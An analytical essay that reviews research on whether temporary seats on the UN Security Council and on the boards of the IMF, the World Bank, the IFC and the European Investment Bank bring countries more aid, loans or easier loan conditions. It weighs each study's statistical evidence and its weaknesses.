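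The estimate is less precise than it looks. In the fullest model, the 95 percent confidence interval runs only from 2.7 to 3.1 fewer conditions, while the raw gap of 1.7 conditions has a margin of error several times as wide. The method estimates a separate error variance for each country, and with about three programmes per country it probably understates the uncertainty. The effect has the same direction in all the models, but a reduction somewhere between small and large is a fairer reading than a figure accurate to a fraction of a condition.

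The type of condition also matters:

- **Prior actions** are changes that a government must make before the first payment. Members had fewer of them.
- **Performance criteria** are targets, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit, that a government must meet to receive later payments. Members had fewer of these too, although the result loses significance in the smaller samples.
- **Structural benchmarks** are looser reforms, such as a new banking law. Missing one does not automatically stop the money. The evidence of a reduction here is weaker.

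Members thus got relief mainly on the conditions that decide whether the money arrives. The relief was clearest in programmes for the poorest countries, and it fell mostly on debt, foreign reserves, government borrowing and price controls. But members had more conditions than other countries on public sector management. Dreher and colleagues guess that governments accept these extra conditions because they are easy to evade. The range of policy areas a programme covered hardly changed. A count also gives every condition the same weight, so a programme with five minor reporting rules looks harsher than one that requires the government to close a state bank.

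The two main cases are less clear-cut than the averages. Kenya's programme of 1996 to 1999 had two conditions per quarter, while its programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003, when it was off the Council, had between 3.75 and 5.25. In its two years on the Council, Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. But the IMF agreed to the programme in March 1996, seven months before the Assembly elected Kenya to the Council. Either the shareholders gave Kenya easy terms at the start because they expected it to win a seat, or those terms had another cause.

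Zimbabwe entered an IMF programme in September 1992, between two Council votes on Iraq in which it sided with the United States. The journalist John Pilger reported that Zimbabwe had faced a threat of tougher IMF conditions if it did not side with Washington. It had to take only two prior actions (steps required before the IMF approves a loan), against an average of about eight, but its total number of conditions per quarter was almost exactly average. John Bolton, then the US official responsible for international organisations, confirmed to Dreher and colleagues that Washington had pressed members over important resolutions, though he did not recall using the IMF to do it.

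### What the voting records add

All these comparisons treat every Council member alike. Dreher and colleagues applied to both lenders the split by voting record that they used for US aid. The table converts their coefficients into percentage changes, measured against countries off the Council:

| | All members | Always voted with the US | Broke with the US at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +18% | +42% | +1% |
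| IMF loans | +7% | +51% | −20% |
| World Bank loans | +30% | +51% | +16% |

For the IMF, the average effect of 7 percent is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because a large gain for members that voted with the United States offsets an apparent loss for those that did not. The loss alone could be chance, but the gap between the two groups is highly significant. At the World Bank, members that broke with the United States may also have gained, and the gap between the groups is not statistically significant. The Bank therefore provides the weakest evidence that the vote matters more than the seat.

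The 51 percent for IMF loans may mean that loyal members received loans more often, which would fit the earlier finding that a seat does not make loans larger. Dreher and colleagues take the logarithm of one plus each year's new lending, and include the years with no new loan. The average loan in their sample was 422 million SDR (the IMF's unit of account, equivalent here to about $600 million), or 6.05 on this scale. A seat that raised the yearly chance of such a loan by seven percentage points, without changing its size, would raise the average by 0.42, close to the estimated effect of 0.41.

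The bigger difficulty is that Council members usually vote the same way. In about half of all cases, a member went a whole year without voting differently from the United States. Dreher and colleagues therefore treat a single disagreement as a notable signal, which is reasonable when disagreement is so rare. But a perfect record is harder to keep in a year with more votes. A member that sides with the United States on 99 votes out of 100 has a 90 percent chance of a perfect record over ten votes, but only a 48 percent chance over 73, the number of resolutions the Council passed in 1998.

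The pattern held when the analysis used the share of votes that each member cast against the United States. It also held for resolutions on Israel alone, where the United States often stands alone and a vote in its favour is more informative. Votes on resolutions that attracted a lot of attention accounted for most of the association. The result is therefore unlikely to come from routine resolutions that everyone supports.

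Voting records don't show what happened before the vote. A member may have weakened a draft in private and then voted for it, or accepted money to drop an objection that never became public. Either would be recorded as a yes. A member that always voted with the buyer may also have sincerely agreed, in which case the buyer paid for votes it would have got free.

### Aid for friends, loans for the others

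The dirty-work hypothesis predicts more specifically that friendly members should receive US aid and unfriendly ones should receive loans. Dreher and colleagues first defined a friend as a country that had received any US aid between five and two years earlier. Among these countries, members with a perfect voting record got more US aid but no clear increase in loans. Among other countries, US aid did not rise, but IMF loans rose by more than 200 percent and World Bank loans by more than 150 percent.

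Those large percentages rest on very few cases. About 80 percent of the observations are of countries receiving US aid. If roughly 6 percent of the 6,141 observations are of Council members, a fifth of those are of members that received no aid, and half of that fifth are of members with a perfect record, fewer than 40 observations are left. The true number is unlikely to be much higher.

A finer measure, based on how closely each country had voted with the United States in the General Assembly, shows the same pattern. US aid went to the closer countries, and IMF loans roughly doubled for the most distant ones. Copelovitch and Powers give reasons to distrust that measure, but their criticism does not apply to the one based on past aid, so the evidence for the split does not rest entirely on voting records. Dreher and colleagues also looked at two lenders over which the United States has much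 less influence, the Islamic Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Voting with the United States brought no extra loans from either, as one would expect if such loans result from US influence over the lender.

The aid for friends is harder to explain than the loans for adversaries. A close ally would probably vote with the United States anyway, so a careful buyer would spend its money on undecided members instead. Dreher and colleagues checked whether undecided countries gained the most and found that the original pattern still held. Perhaps allies need paying too, because a vote for sanctions or war can be unpopular at home. Or perhaps some of the aid rewards friendship in general, which a seat makes more visible. Either explanation would produce the 42 percent, but the aid is payment for votes only under the first.

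Ecuador is an ambiguous example of loans in return for votes. President Rodrigo Borja had turned away from the country's pro-American policies, and US aid fell while Ecuador sat on the Council in 1991 and 1992. World Bank lending, however, rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, and was $173 million in 1991. Ecuador voted for twelve resolutions on Iraq and abstained on two. This fits the hypothesis that Council members receive loans for their votes well, except that the largest increase in lending came in 1990, mostly before Ecuador's election.

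The 2006 study describes Tanzania as a member that the IMF rewarded with a small loan on easy terms in 1975. The vote study describes it as a friendly country that the United States rewarded directly, with aid that rose from $38 million to $116 million. Both could be true, but the IMF attributed its lending to the oil crisis, and Dreher and colleagues themselves report that the IMF never paid out the loan it had agreed with Tanzania in August 1975. Tanzania had voted with the United States on every resolution passed in 1975, but in 1976 it voted for resolutions on South Africa and East Timor on which the United States abstained. The IMF may have withheld the money because of those votes or because Tanzania failed to meet the loan's terms.

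### Other buyers

If Council votes can be bought, permanent members other than the United States are likely to buy them too. Dreher and colleagues ran their tests for the other four and found similar results for France and Britain but not for China or Russia. The French and British results are weaker evidence than they seem, because France and Britain usually vote with the United States, so a member that votes with one of the three has normally voted with all of them.

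Japan is a more independent case. It has campaigned for a permanent seat, and by 2008 it had won more temporary terms than any other country. It is a leading shareholder in the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region. Lim and Vreeland (2013) studied Japan's part in this trade. Dreher and colleagues cite their work as evidence that regional development banks favour countries that matter to their most powerful members. Payments through a bank might also help explain why Kuziemko and Werker found no increase in Japan's own aid to Council members.

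Mikulaschek (2016), in *Issue linkage across international organizations*, asked whether EU member states receive more from the EU budget while they hold a temporary Council seat. Dreher and colleagues list Mikulaschek's research among the studies that link a seat to better treatment by donors and international organisations. Most EU states are rich, whereas the IMF premium appears only among low- and middle-income countries. A gain for EU members would therefore mean that a state need not be poor to trade its vote. It need only want something from a body in which the buyer has influence, as France and Britain both had over the EU budget until Britain left.

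### What the seat is worth to a government with its own opinions

Because the money comes from outside buyers, a seat is worth less to a government that may want to vote against them. Dreher and colleagues describe how a new member has to weigh the value of the loan against the chance that it will want to oppose the IMF's large shareholders in a vote.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the extra lending is worth L to the government, that p is the chance of a vote in which the lender wants it to go against its own wishes, and that doing so would cost it c. If that vote comes, the government can sell its vote and bear the cost c, or vote as it likes and lose L. It will choose whichever costs less, so the seat is worth L − p × min(L, c). If L is $10 million, p is one in five and c is $40 million, the government would refuse to sell, and the seat would be worth $8 million. If c were $6 million,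 it would sell, and the seat would be worth $8.8 million.

This assumes that a government that refuses loses only the premium. Yemen lost much more after voting against the Gulf War resolution in 1990. The US ended its aid to Yemen, and the vote may also have closed off other sources of money, since Yemen did not get an IMF programme for another six years despite its dire need.

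## Seats on the World Bank board and other development bank boards

A government can benefit from a seat on the World Bank's board without anyone outside the Bank paying for its vote, because the Bank lends its own money. This removes much of the risk that lowers the value of a Security Council seat, since nobody will demand a vote for a war the government opposes. Directors may have to support each other's loans, but a government loses almost nothing by backing a road on another continent.

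### More than double the lending from the IBRD

In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Kaja and Werker (2010) compared the funding of developing countries on and off the board. Members could expect more than twice as much as non-members from the IBRD, the arm that lends at close to market rates, and the average bonus was $60 million in loans. That is almost four times the $16 million a year in extra US aid that Kuziemko and Werker estimated for Security Council members, but IBRD loans have to be repaid, so they are worth much less than the same amount in grants.

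If an extra $60 million a year more than doubles a country's funding, the usual amount must be less than $60 million a year. This inference is rough, because a percentage effect and a dollar average can come from different equations, but it suggests that the typical member borrows modest amounts.

IBRD loans are also large. In the year to June 2026 the average project was about $340 million, so a bonus of $60 million a year would amount to one extra project of that size roughly every six years. Loans were smaller in the period Kaja and Werker studied, but the same reasoning applies. A seat probably makes a large loan more likely or brings it sooner, and a loan that comes two years early is worth far less to a government than one it would not otherwise have received.

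The bonus rises in years when many governments want IBRD loans, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. This makes sense if a seat helps a country get its projects funded ahead of others, since that help matters mainly when the Bank has to make some sound projects wait.

### Votes and boardroom norms

Kaja and Werker think that informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain the $60 million bonus better than voting power does. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2024) note in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* that the board approves almost every project, and that directors' occasional no votes don't change the outcome. This supports Kaja and Werker's view, because a vote that rarely affects decisions gives a director little leverage to obtain that much money.

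The World Bank's board lost much of its formal power early on. *Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Foreign Aid* (Denly 2021) describes how John McCloy, the Bank's second president, refused in 1947 to work under the tight political control his predecessor had accepted. The directors gave way. Since then the Bank's managers have drawn up the loan proposals and the board has mostly ratified them, and even US opposition rarely stops a loan.

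As at the IMF, a director must exert influence before a proposal reaches the board, or through relations with the other directors. Dreher, Lang and Richert (2017), in *The Political Economy of International Finance Corporation Lending*, take from Kaja and Werker the idea that directors who frequently meet start to trade favours, each supporting the loans the others care about and expecting the same in return. Staff then have a reason to prepare first the proposals that a director will support. A director also learns what the Bank is keen to fund and can tell the ministry at home.

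None of this requires many votes, so it could work for a director who controls 1 or 2 percent of them. But Kaja and Werker's finding about the most influential seats fits this explanation less well. If those seats are influential partly because of their votes, then voting power matters somewhat when money is short, and an equal exchange of favours between directors can't fully explain the results.

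### IDA and allocation by formula

Kaja and Werker found no significant bonus from IDA, the World Bank arm that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest states. They suggested two reasons: directors may feel it is wrong to redirect money meant for the very poor, and IDA uses a formula to decide how much each country can get.

The political scientist Kevin Morrison, whose work Denly builds on, examined the formula using data from 1977 to 2002. Board members received more IDA money than other eligible countries before 1989 but no more afterwards, as staff ratings of each country's policies came to govern the allocation. The earlier premium counts against the moral explanation, since IDA's borrowers were just as poor before 1989. It may also explain why Kaja and Werker found no IDA premium, since an average over both periods could easily hide one that existed only in the first.

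Staff produce the rating, the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment, every year. It covers economic management, structural policies, social inclusion and equity, and public sector management. The team that works on a country scores it, partly using indicators published by other organisations, and consults colleagues across the Bank before the scores become final.

In an invented and much simplified example, a fund divides $250 million between two countries of 10 million people each, in proportion to population (in millions) times the square of each country's rating. Country A has a rating of 3 and country B a rating of 4, so their weights are 90 and 160, and A gets $90 million and B gets $160 million. If A joins the board, it still gets $90 million, because the formula does not include board seats.

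A's director could gain only by persuading staff to raise A's rating. An increase from 3 to 3.5 would raise A's allocation by $18 million, to about $108 million, and the extra money would come out of B's share in the same year. When a board considers loans one by one, B's director can back A's project now and collect the favour later, but under the formula B's director would be voting to cut B's own allocation.

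Denly points out that ratings are hard to manipulate because a government would have to influence hundreds of staff, many of them new each year, as well as the people who compile the outside indicators. Morrison tested whether board members received better ratings and found no evidence that they did, either during the Cold War or after it.

The timing isn't conclusive, because much else changed around 1989. The Cold War was ending, US influence over the Bank was shifting, and many poor countries owed the IBRD more than before. IDA's borrowers are also, on average, weaker states than the IBRD's, which might explain some of the difference between the two arms without any formula. But a rule that leaves no room for a director's requests is a simple explanation for the premium's disappearance, which happened in the arm of the Bank that used the rule.

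Politics persisted at IDA despite the formula. IDA caps the allocations of some very populous countries, so the formula does not fully determine them. Donor governments have fought over what the ratings should measure, and from the late 1980s they pressed for their own concerns, such as the environment, gender and military spending. This kind of influence belongs to the governments that pay for IDA, and a poor country with a temporary seat has little part in it.

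Whoever sets up a fund to compensate states could largely decide in advance what a seat on its board would be worth, because a seat would be valuable if the board approved payments case by case but would have little cash value if a fixed formula set them.

### Do the ratings explain the IBRD bonus too?

The formula applies to cheap lending, but Denly found, using more than thirty years of World Bank data, that the ratings also predict IBRD loans. A temporary seat on the Security Council, closeness to US foreign policy and a seat on the Bank's board each predicted lending to some extent, but less consistently than the ratings did.

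Denly then added the ratings to the equations of as many earlier studies as possible and reran them. The findings mostly held up for studies of narrow questions, such as how the Bank prepares a project. The conclusions changed for studies of a country's total projects or lending, the sort of outcome Kaja and Werker examined.

This weakens confidence in the doubling, though it is unclear by how much. A seat can still raise lending even if ratings matter more. If board members do not get better ratings, controlling for ratings should barely change the estimated effect of a seat. A large change would more likely come from dropping the countries and years that have no ratings. Still, a result that depends on which years are in the sample is a weaker basis for pricing a seat than one that holds in all years.

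The evidence of a political premium is weaker at regional development banks. None of Denly's political measures predicted more lending at the African and Asian Development Banks, which copied the World Bank's rating system. At the Asian Development Bank, this held after Denly accounted for each borrower's closeness to Japan, whose influence there Lim and Vreeland had studied. These tests cover only ten to fifteen years, so they could miss a small effect.

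### Loans to companies

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. Its official purpose is to support projects in poorer countries that could not find enough private money on reasonable terms. In 2010 it approved a loan to renovate a five-star Mövenpick hotel in Accra, the capital of Ghana, through a company owned by a Saudi prince. Dreher and colleagues think such a project could probably have found private money, and they suspected that governments on the IFC's board were steering loans.

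They collected 3,223 loans from 1995 to 2015, worth $101 billion in 2010 dollars. For each loan they recorded the project's country and the country where the company had its headquarters, which they often had to look up by hand. The Accra hotel counts as a project in Ghana by a Saudi company. A government on the board might want a loan that brings investment into its country or one that helps a national company abroad.

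The comparison excludes countries that were always on the board, because they have no years without a seat. Among the rest, 39 percent of board members hosted a new IFC project in a given year, compared with 31 percent of countries not on the board. The gap was wider for companies, at 58 percent against 29 percent.

Dreher and colleagues then compared each country with itself and estimated the chance of a loan in the years around a term on the board. The figures below are percentage points above the country's chance in more distant years:

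| | Project in the country | Loan to a company from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| Year before | +5.7 | +7.3 |
| On the board | +9.3 | +8.5 |
| Year after | +9.4 | +0.9 |
| Two years after | +3.2 | −1.1 |

About 47 percent of eligible countries host a project in an average year, so an increase of 9.3 percentage points raises the chance by about a fifth. The increase for companies is similar.

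Only the figures for years on the board are statistically distinguishable from zero. Dreher and colleagues take this as a sign that the seat itself made the difference, but the table supports that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Countries were as likely to host a project in the year after their term as during it, which may mean that projects agreed during the term took time to win approval. Loans to companies had already increased two years before the term began. Most of these figures have a margin of error of ten points or more, so the data cannot distinguish 8.5 from 7.3.

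The money at stake is also small. Dreher and colleagues calculate that at least $150 million a year, or 3 percent of IFC lending, reflects the political influence of the 25 countries on the board. That is $6 million a year for each seat, a tenth of the bonus Kaja and Werker found, and it goes to companies, so the government gains only indirectly, through jobs, taxes and the gratitude of business. The companies pay interest close to market rates, but they get longer to repay and cheap technical help, and other lenders may trust a project more once the IFC has vetted it.

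The dataset also allows a test of whether directors do each other favours. In any year, the chance that one country hosted a project by a company from another was 0.03 percent if neither country was on the board, 0.16 percent if one was and 0.59 percent if both were. Much of this gap reflects the kind of countries that sit on boards, since the pairs that served together already had a 0.49 percent chance in the years before they did. Their chance fell to 0.19 percent after they stopped serving together.

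Dreher and colleagues therefore compared each pair of countries with itself over time, and used a separate constant for each country in each year to remove anything that made a country more attractive to the IFC in general. Serving together still appeared to raise the chance of a shared project by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. That increase is large next to the usual rate of 0.07 percent, but in the strictest version of the test it could be due to chance. The result was clearer for projects that a country's own companies carried out at home. The chance of such a project rose by about ten percentage points, from 30 percent, while the country was on the board. Directors thus seem to have done more for their own countries' companies than for each other's.

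### The region where the director works

The European Investment Bank (EIB) lends mainly within the European Union, and lent about €76 billion in 2017. Every member state always has a director on its board, so states with seats can't be compared to states without them. In *The political economy of multilateral lending to European regions*, Asatryan and Havlik (2020) instead examined whether the region where a director worked received more loans. Directors serve part-time and keep their main jobs, mostly as senior officials in their home countries.

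The study traced the careers of 470 directors and alternate directors who served between 1959 and 2015. Its main estimate covers 266 regions from 1990 onwards. It compares each region with itself over time and with other regions of the same country in the same year, so a national recession or a change of government cannot produce the result. When someone who had worked in a region sat on the board, that region's chance of getting at least one loan in a year rose by 17 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The rise began when the director arrived and disappeared almost as soon as they left. Lending had not been growing noticeably faster in those regions beforehand.

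Large infrastructure projects account for the whole increase. Among regions that received loans, those with a director did not receive more in total. When Asatryan and Havlik considered together whether a region received loans and how much it received, they found that lending relative to the size of the regional economy rose by 98 percent. That figure comes from treating the coefficient of 0.98 as a percentage. Converting it from logarithms, as with the Security Council estimates, would give about 167 percent.

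To test whether the effect was a fluke of a few regions, one check assigned directors to regions at random a thousand times. The real estimate was larger than almost all the random ones. But leaving out the years 1999 to 2008 cut the estimate roughly in half and made it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is also concentrated, with 435 of the 470 directors coming from capital regions. Without those regions the effect remains, at 19 points, but that estimate depends on at most 35 directors.

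Directors may be favouring their home regions, or they may know which projects there are worth funding. Asatryan and Havlik lean towards favouritism as the explanation. Directors with long experience in a region, who should know it best, did not bring it more loans, and the extra money went to huge projects that were already well known. There were also faint signs that directors who later changed jobs had steered loans towards their future region near the end of their time on the board, but the sample of job changers was small. Asatryan and Havlik do not rule out that directors were acting on better information.

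For a government that wants to know what a seat is worth, the bigger problem is that the EIB comparison stays within one country. If a loan goes to the capital instead of a provincial port, the state as a whole gains nothing. The result is good evidence that individual directors can move money, but it doesn't show how much a state gains.

### What the money pays for

A seat could also change what the World Bank funds in a country without changing the total. Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2024), in *Issue congruence in international organizations*, compared the Bank's spending with the priorities that officials and other local groups named in 269 surveys across 114 countries between 2012 and 2022. They argue that spending matches these priorities better when borrowing countries have formal ways to take part in decisions, and worse when donors restrict what their money can pay for.

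None of the dollar estimates would include this benefit. A government that wants power lines and gets $50 million for them is better off than one that gets $50 million for a training scheme it never asked for, but a study of lending totals would count both the same. The surveys cover only priorities, so they can't be used to put a dollar value on a better match.

### How much could selection explain?

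Constituencies choose their own directors, and the countries they choose differ sharply from the rest. In the IFC data, the median income per person was about $12,000 in countries that held a seat for part of the period and about $3,000 in countries without one. Before Dreher and colleagues compared each country with itself, a seat seemed to raise the chance of hosting a project by 27 percentage points. When they compared a country's years with a seat to all its other years, the estimate fell to 5.5 points. Permanent differences between countries therefore accounted for about four fifths of the apparent premium, and a study that ignored them would greatly overestimate the effect of a seat.

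Changes within a country are harder to control for. Kaja and Werker looked at the two years before and after a country's time on the board, and Dreher and colleagues adopted the same check. As with terms on the Security Council, this accounts well for slow trends in a country's importance, but not for a government that times its term to suit its borrowing.

Suppose a country borrows $40 million from the IBRD every year and another $240 million for a dam once a decade. It sits on the board for two years in ten, and the seat has no effect on lending. If the government asks its constituency for the seat in the years when it is negotiating the dam loan, lending averages $160 million a year during the term and $40 million a year otherwise. The apparent premium is $120 million a year, and lending looks normal in the years before and after the term.

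If the dam loan falls outside the term, the seat appears to lower lending by $30 million a year. If the timing were random, the loan would fall inside the term one time in five, and the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. The average would show a false premium of $60 million a year if governments matched the loan to the term three times in five.

Such timing would be hard to arrange, because large projects take years to prepare and a government usually has to share the seat with neighbours who have plans of their own. It is still possible, because a government that expects a seat to help would want one just when its projects are ready. Some of the resulting premium would then be real, since the government presumably had a reason to expect the seat to help. Selection probably inflates the $60 million, perhaps by a lot, but governments would need unusually good timing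 for it to account for the whole sum.

Comparing pairs of countries at the IFC gives some further protection, since a government has little control over when another country joins the board. But the result that holds up best concerns a country's companies at home, where there is no second country. There, a government whose companies are growing quickly might gain influence and IFC projects in the same years.

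Luongo's *Small States at the IMF* avoids most of these doubts by using only constituencies with a pre-set rotation, but none of these development bank studies includes a comparable test.

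## Seats on the IMF board

Luongo's test relies on the rotating seats of two African constituencies, and he reported the results in two drafts of a working paper in 2025. An earlier study of IMF seats covered countries of every kind and found that those on the board borrowed more.

### Larger loans and larger repayments

Malan (2018), in *Does being an IMF executive board member (Re)pay?*, studied 99 countries from 1984 to 2014. A position on the board raised a country's loans from the IMF by about 0.5 points and its repayments by about 0.2 points. The abstract gives no unit for these points, so they can't support a dollar price for the seat. If they are differences in logarithms, like the estimates for US aid, loans were about 65 percent larger and repayments about 22 percent larger. If they are percentages of national income, a country with an economy of $20 billion would borrow $100 million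 more and repay $40 million more, whatever it usually borrowed.

The effect on repayments may have nothing to do with politics, since a government that borrows more has more to repay a few years later. A government may also repay more promptly while its official sits on the creditor's board. Either way, the loan is valuable to the government mostly because it provides money during a crisis.

Luongo objects that Malan's method can correct only for measured differences between countries, so it misses a government's skill in dealing with the IMF. Some comparisons are also poor. For example, Switzerland and Poland take turns in their constituency's seat, while Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and the other members never supply the director, so comparing Poland with Kazakhstan would reveal little about the seat itself.

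### Taking turns in two African constituencies

One of the two African constituencies is mostly English-speaking and the other mostly French-speaking. A country usually supplies the alternate director, who serves one two-year term in the English-speaking group or two in the French-speaking one and then becomes the director. Small members such as Cape Verde, Eswatini and The Gambia have had a turn.

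His equation for conditions in the August draft, in simplified form, is:

conditions = β × seat + waiting time + other factors + country effect + year effect + error

Here β is the number of extra conditions a country faces in a year when it holds the seat. The waiting time covers how long the country has been off the board and whether it has ever served. With it included, the equation compares a country whose turn has come with others that have waited about as long.

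Countries do take turns on the board, but not always. Luongo's model, which includes the waiting time, explained about 56 percent of the variation in which countries joined the board. A country that had just left was unlikely to return for many years. But countries that got no seat soon after joining their constituency became less likely to get one over time, so some members may never have a turn.

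In January, Luongo had not yet been able to verify that the order was fixed in advance, so he relied on a similar arrangement among many of the same countries at the World Bank. He also estimated that a country with a past IMF programme was 7 percentage points more likely to join the board in a given year, and 25 points more likely in the English-speaking group. This matters because past borrowers are also the most likely to borrow again. The August draft doesn't list past borrowing among the predictors, but the estimate is nearly the same, at 6 points. It falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level, and the August tables no longer mark results significant at 10 percent, as the January ones did. The main result on conditions, however, barely changes when Luongo controls for past borrowing.

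Another weakness of a fixed rotation is that governments can still choose when to borrow. A government that knows its turn is two years away can put off a programme until then, if its finances allow. The seat would then seem to bring extra programmes when it had only delayed them. Governments in a severe crisis can't wait, which limits the problem, but Luongo's data also include milder cases.

### More conditions and no larger loans

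Both drafts cover 1980 to 2019 and leave out the IMF's concessional loans, the cheap ones for its poorest members, because Luongo considers the other loans more open to political interference. The results and the explanation changed between the drafts:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the main test compares | IMF programmes | Countries in each year, with or without a programme |
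| Conditions for countries with a seat | 2 to 2.4 times as many per programme | About 4 more per year |
| Chance of a programme | 2 percentage points higher, which could be chance | 13 to 16 points higher, with only the 16 significant at 5 percent |
| Size of the loan | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Luongo's explanation | Leaders blame the IMF for reforms they want | Leaders use conditions to weaken opponents and please the public |

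The August figure of four extra conditions has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 6.9. This is a large increase, since the average across all countries and years is about seven conditions. Directors and alternates had almost the same effect. Because alternates have no votes of their own, Luongo takes this as a sign that their influence comes from being able to break the board's consensus.

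The August draft counts a year without a programme as a year with zero conditions. Côte d'Ivoire held a seat in 1993 and 1994 but had a programme only in 1994, when it faced 23 conditions. Most earlier studies would drop 1993. Luongo keeps it because a seat may make a programme more likely, in which case a study of borrowers alone would compare governments that borrowed for different reasons.

The four extra conditions mix two effects, because a country can have more conditions in a year if each programme is stricter or if it is in a programme more often. Luongo's data contain about 17 conditions for each year under a programme, so a 16-point higher chance of being in one would by itself add about 2.7 conditions a year. The 13-point estimate would add about 2.2. By this rough calculation, between half and two thirds of the increase could come from more frequent borrowing.

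Stricter programmes seem to account for the rest. In years with a programme, countries with a seat had about 40 percent more conditions than others, a clear increase but far below the doubling in the January draft. The size also depends on the type of equation. When Luongo used one designed for counts and kept the observations with zero conditions, countries with a seat had four times as many conditions with few controls and 2.7 times as many with the full set, though the second estimate was not significant at the 5 percent level. All these estimates show more conditions for countries with a seat, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

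Neither draft supports Malan's finding of larger loans. In the August draft, the estimated effect on loan size was negative with few controls and positive with many, and neither estimate differed significantly from zero. These tests used only about 100 programmes, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the studies of Security Council members also found that members got more programmes but not larger ones.

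### What directors do when nobody votes

Even a director who almost never casts a decisive vote can speak in board discussions, and the IMF keeps detailed minutes of them. The board usually meets several times a week and works mostly from papers that IMF staff prepare. *Formal governance matters* (Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis, 2025) covers all the directors' comments from 3,111 discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. The directors from the United States, Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom intervened in ways that tracked their countries' trade and aid interests, and they often referred to each other's remarks. When they called for freer markets in a country, its later programmes tended to contain more free-market conditions.

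This is good evidence that the discussions matter, or at least that they show what the large shareholders want. It is weaker evidence that the speeches change the programmes. Staff may have already planned the same conditions, and directors may have endorsed plans they had heard about in private. The five countries also hold a large share of the votes, so a director from Malawi who made the same speech might achieve much less.

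Small states mostly seem to use the seat for their own business. Using the same collection of comments, Luongo found that African directors spoke nearly twice as long when the board was discussing their home country as when it was discussing another member of their constituency. Directors from the five large shareholders spoke equally long in both kinds of discussion, so the difference was not simply due to the African directors' home countries being harder cases.

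Directors also get involved before a loan reaches the board. Luongo used records of negotiations between IMF staff and borrowing governments, and found that for countries in the African constituencies, at least one director took part in 10 of 19 negotiations when the country had a seat, compared with 34 of 196 when it didn't. The directors aren't named in the records, but the borrower's own director most likely took part. Edwin Mtei, a former Tanzanian finance minister who served on the board, wrote in his memoirs that he was preoccupied with getting a programme for Tanzania, and could turn to the rest of his job "without too many parochial or nationalist distractions" only after that was settled.

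The seat can also help a state pursue aims other than its own loans. *Power by Proxy* (Arias, Clark and Kaya, 2025) analysed 52,551 internal IMF documents from 1987 to 2017, with particular attention to climate policy. States, even weak ones, advanced their preferences more effectively when they were "proxy leaders", speaking for other states as well as themselves. A government that cares about climate policy would value this influence, but measures of loans or conditions wouldn't capture it.

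In *Guardians of the Balance Sheet*, Angin and Breen used a language model to score the tone of directors' remarks when they approved loans between 1976 and 2017. A borrower's growth, level of democracy and closeness to the large Western shareholders made no measurable difference to the tone. Angin and Breen conclude that directors become more critical of large loans when the IMF is short of uncommitted money. They did not test whether borrowers with their own seat were treated more kindly. But if political bargaining takes place, their results suggest that it happens before the board meeting, which fits the evidence on negotiations.

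Luongo thinks powerful states let small ones shape their own loans in return for going along with everything else, because dissent could be damaging. In 2025 anonymous sources told Bloomberg that about half the board had worried that a large loan to Argentina owed more to President Trump's liking for President Javier Milei than to sound policy. The story embarrassed the IMF, which fits Luongo's view that dissent can do damage. But the board approved the loan anyway, and a threat to dissent is worth less if half the board can object without changing the outcome.

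### A favour or a form of pressure

Extra loan conditions are a benefit of the seat if the government asked for them, and a drawback if powerful states imposed them. Luongo considers a version of the second case in which the large shareholders attach extra conditions to a board member's loan as a threat. The IMF overlooks missed conditions if the member's director cooperates, and enforces them or stops paying out the loan if the director rebels.

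In January he favoured the idea that leaders use the IMF as a scapegoat. One piece of his evidence was that the increase in conditions was concentrated in the more democratic countries, where leaders have more reason to shift blame because they have more to fear from voters. Coercion, he argued, should fall mainly on autocracies. But his estimates imply that in Cape Verde in 1998, the most democratic case in the data, a seat would multiply the number of conditions by more than ten. It is implausible that any government asked for that. Few of the countries that held a seat were democratic, so his estimate for Cape Verde extrapolates far beyond most of the data.

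Luongo also used Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries. He reported that where a government had entered a programme while on the board, trust in the president was about 9 percentage points higher and approval about 13 points higher than where a government had entered one without a seat. These figures omit the equation's separate effect of holding a seat, which is about −8 points for approval in the simpler version. Including it reduces the gain in approval to about 5 points and leaves the gain in trust at 8 or 9. With more controls, the separate effects become so large and erratic that the totals make little sense.

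A government that had negotiated a programme while on the board was 45 percentage points less likely to see the opposition gain votes at the next election, but only four of the 114 cases involved a country with a seat. Those four had slightly fewer conditions on average than the rest, 58 against 62, so extra conditions can't explain why their governments did well.

The August draft drops all three tests and examines the types of condition instead. Luongo reasons that two types should help a leader stay in power. Labour conditions, such as limits on public wages or changes to pensions, can weaken the unions that organise protests. Conditions on poverty, the environment and institutions, such as higher social spending or action against corruption, can make a programme more popular. He cites an experiment in Argentina, Kenya and Pakistan in which people were 24 percent more likely to support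 programmes with such conditions. Leaders should have less use for conditions on debt, privatisation, trade and investment, which the large shareholders tend to want. If powerful states were applying pressure, those conditions should increase.

The table gives the effect of a seat on each type in standard deviations, a common scale for counts that vary by different amounts:

| Type of condition | Effect of a seat | 95 percent confidence interval |
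|---|---|---|
| Labour | +0.21 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Poverty, environment and institutions | +0.47 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Debt, privatisation, trade and investment | +0.28 | −0.04 to 0.59 |

Luongo stresses that only the last of these effects is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But that effect is larger than the one on labour conditions, and it misses significance because its margin of error is wider. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the seat may have raised all three types by a similar amount, as we would expect if countries on the board were simply in IMF programmes more often.

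Luongo's account of labour conditions is also open to doubt. A pay freeze can lead unions to protest, and he himself notes that unions were central to at least two regime changes in Burkina Faso. Leaders may not welcome conditions on corruption or the courts either, even if the public supports them.

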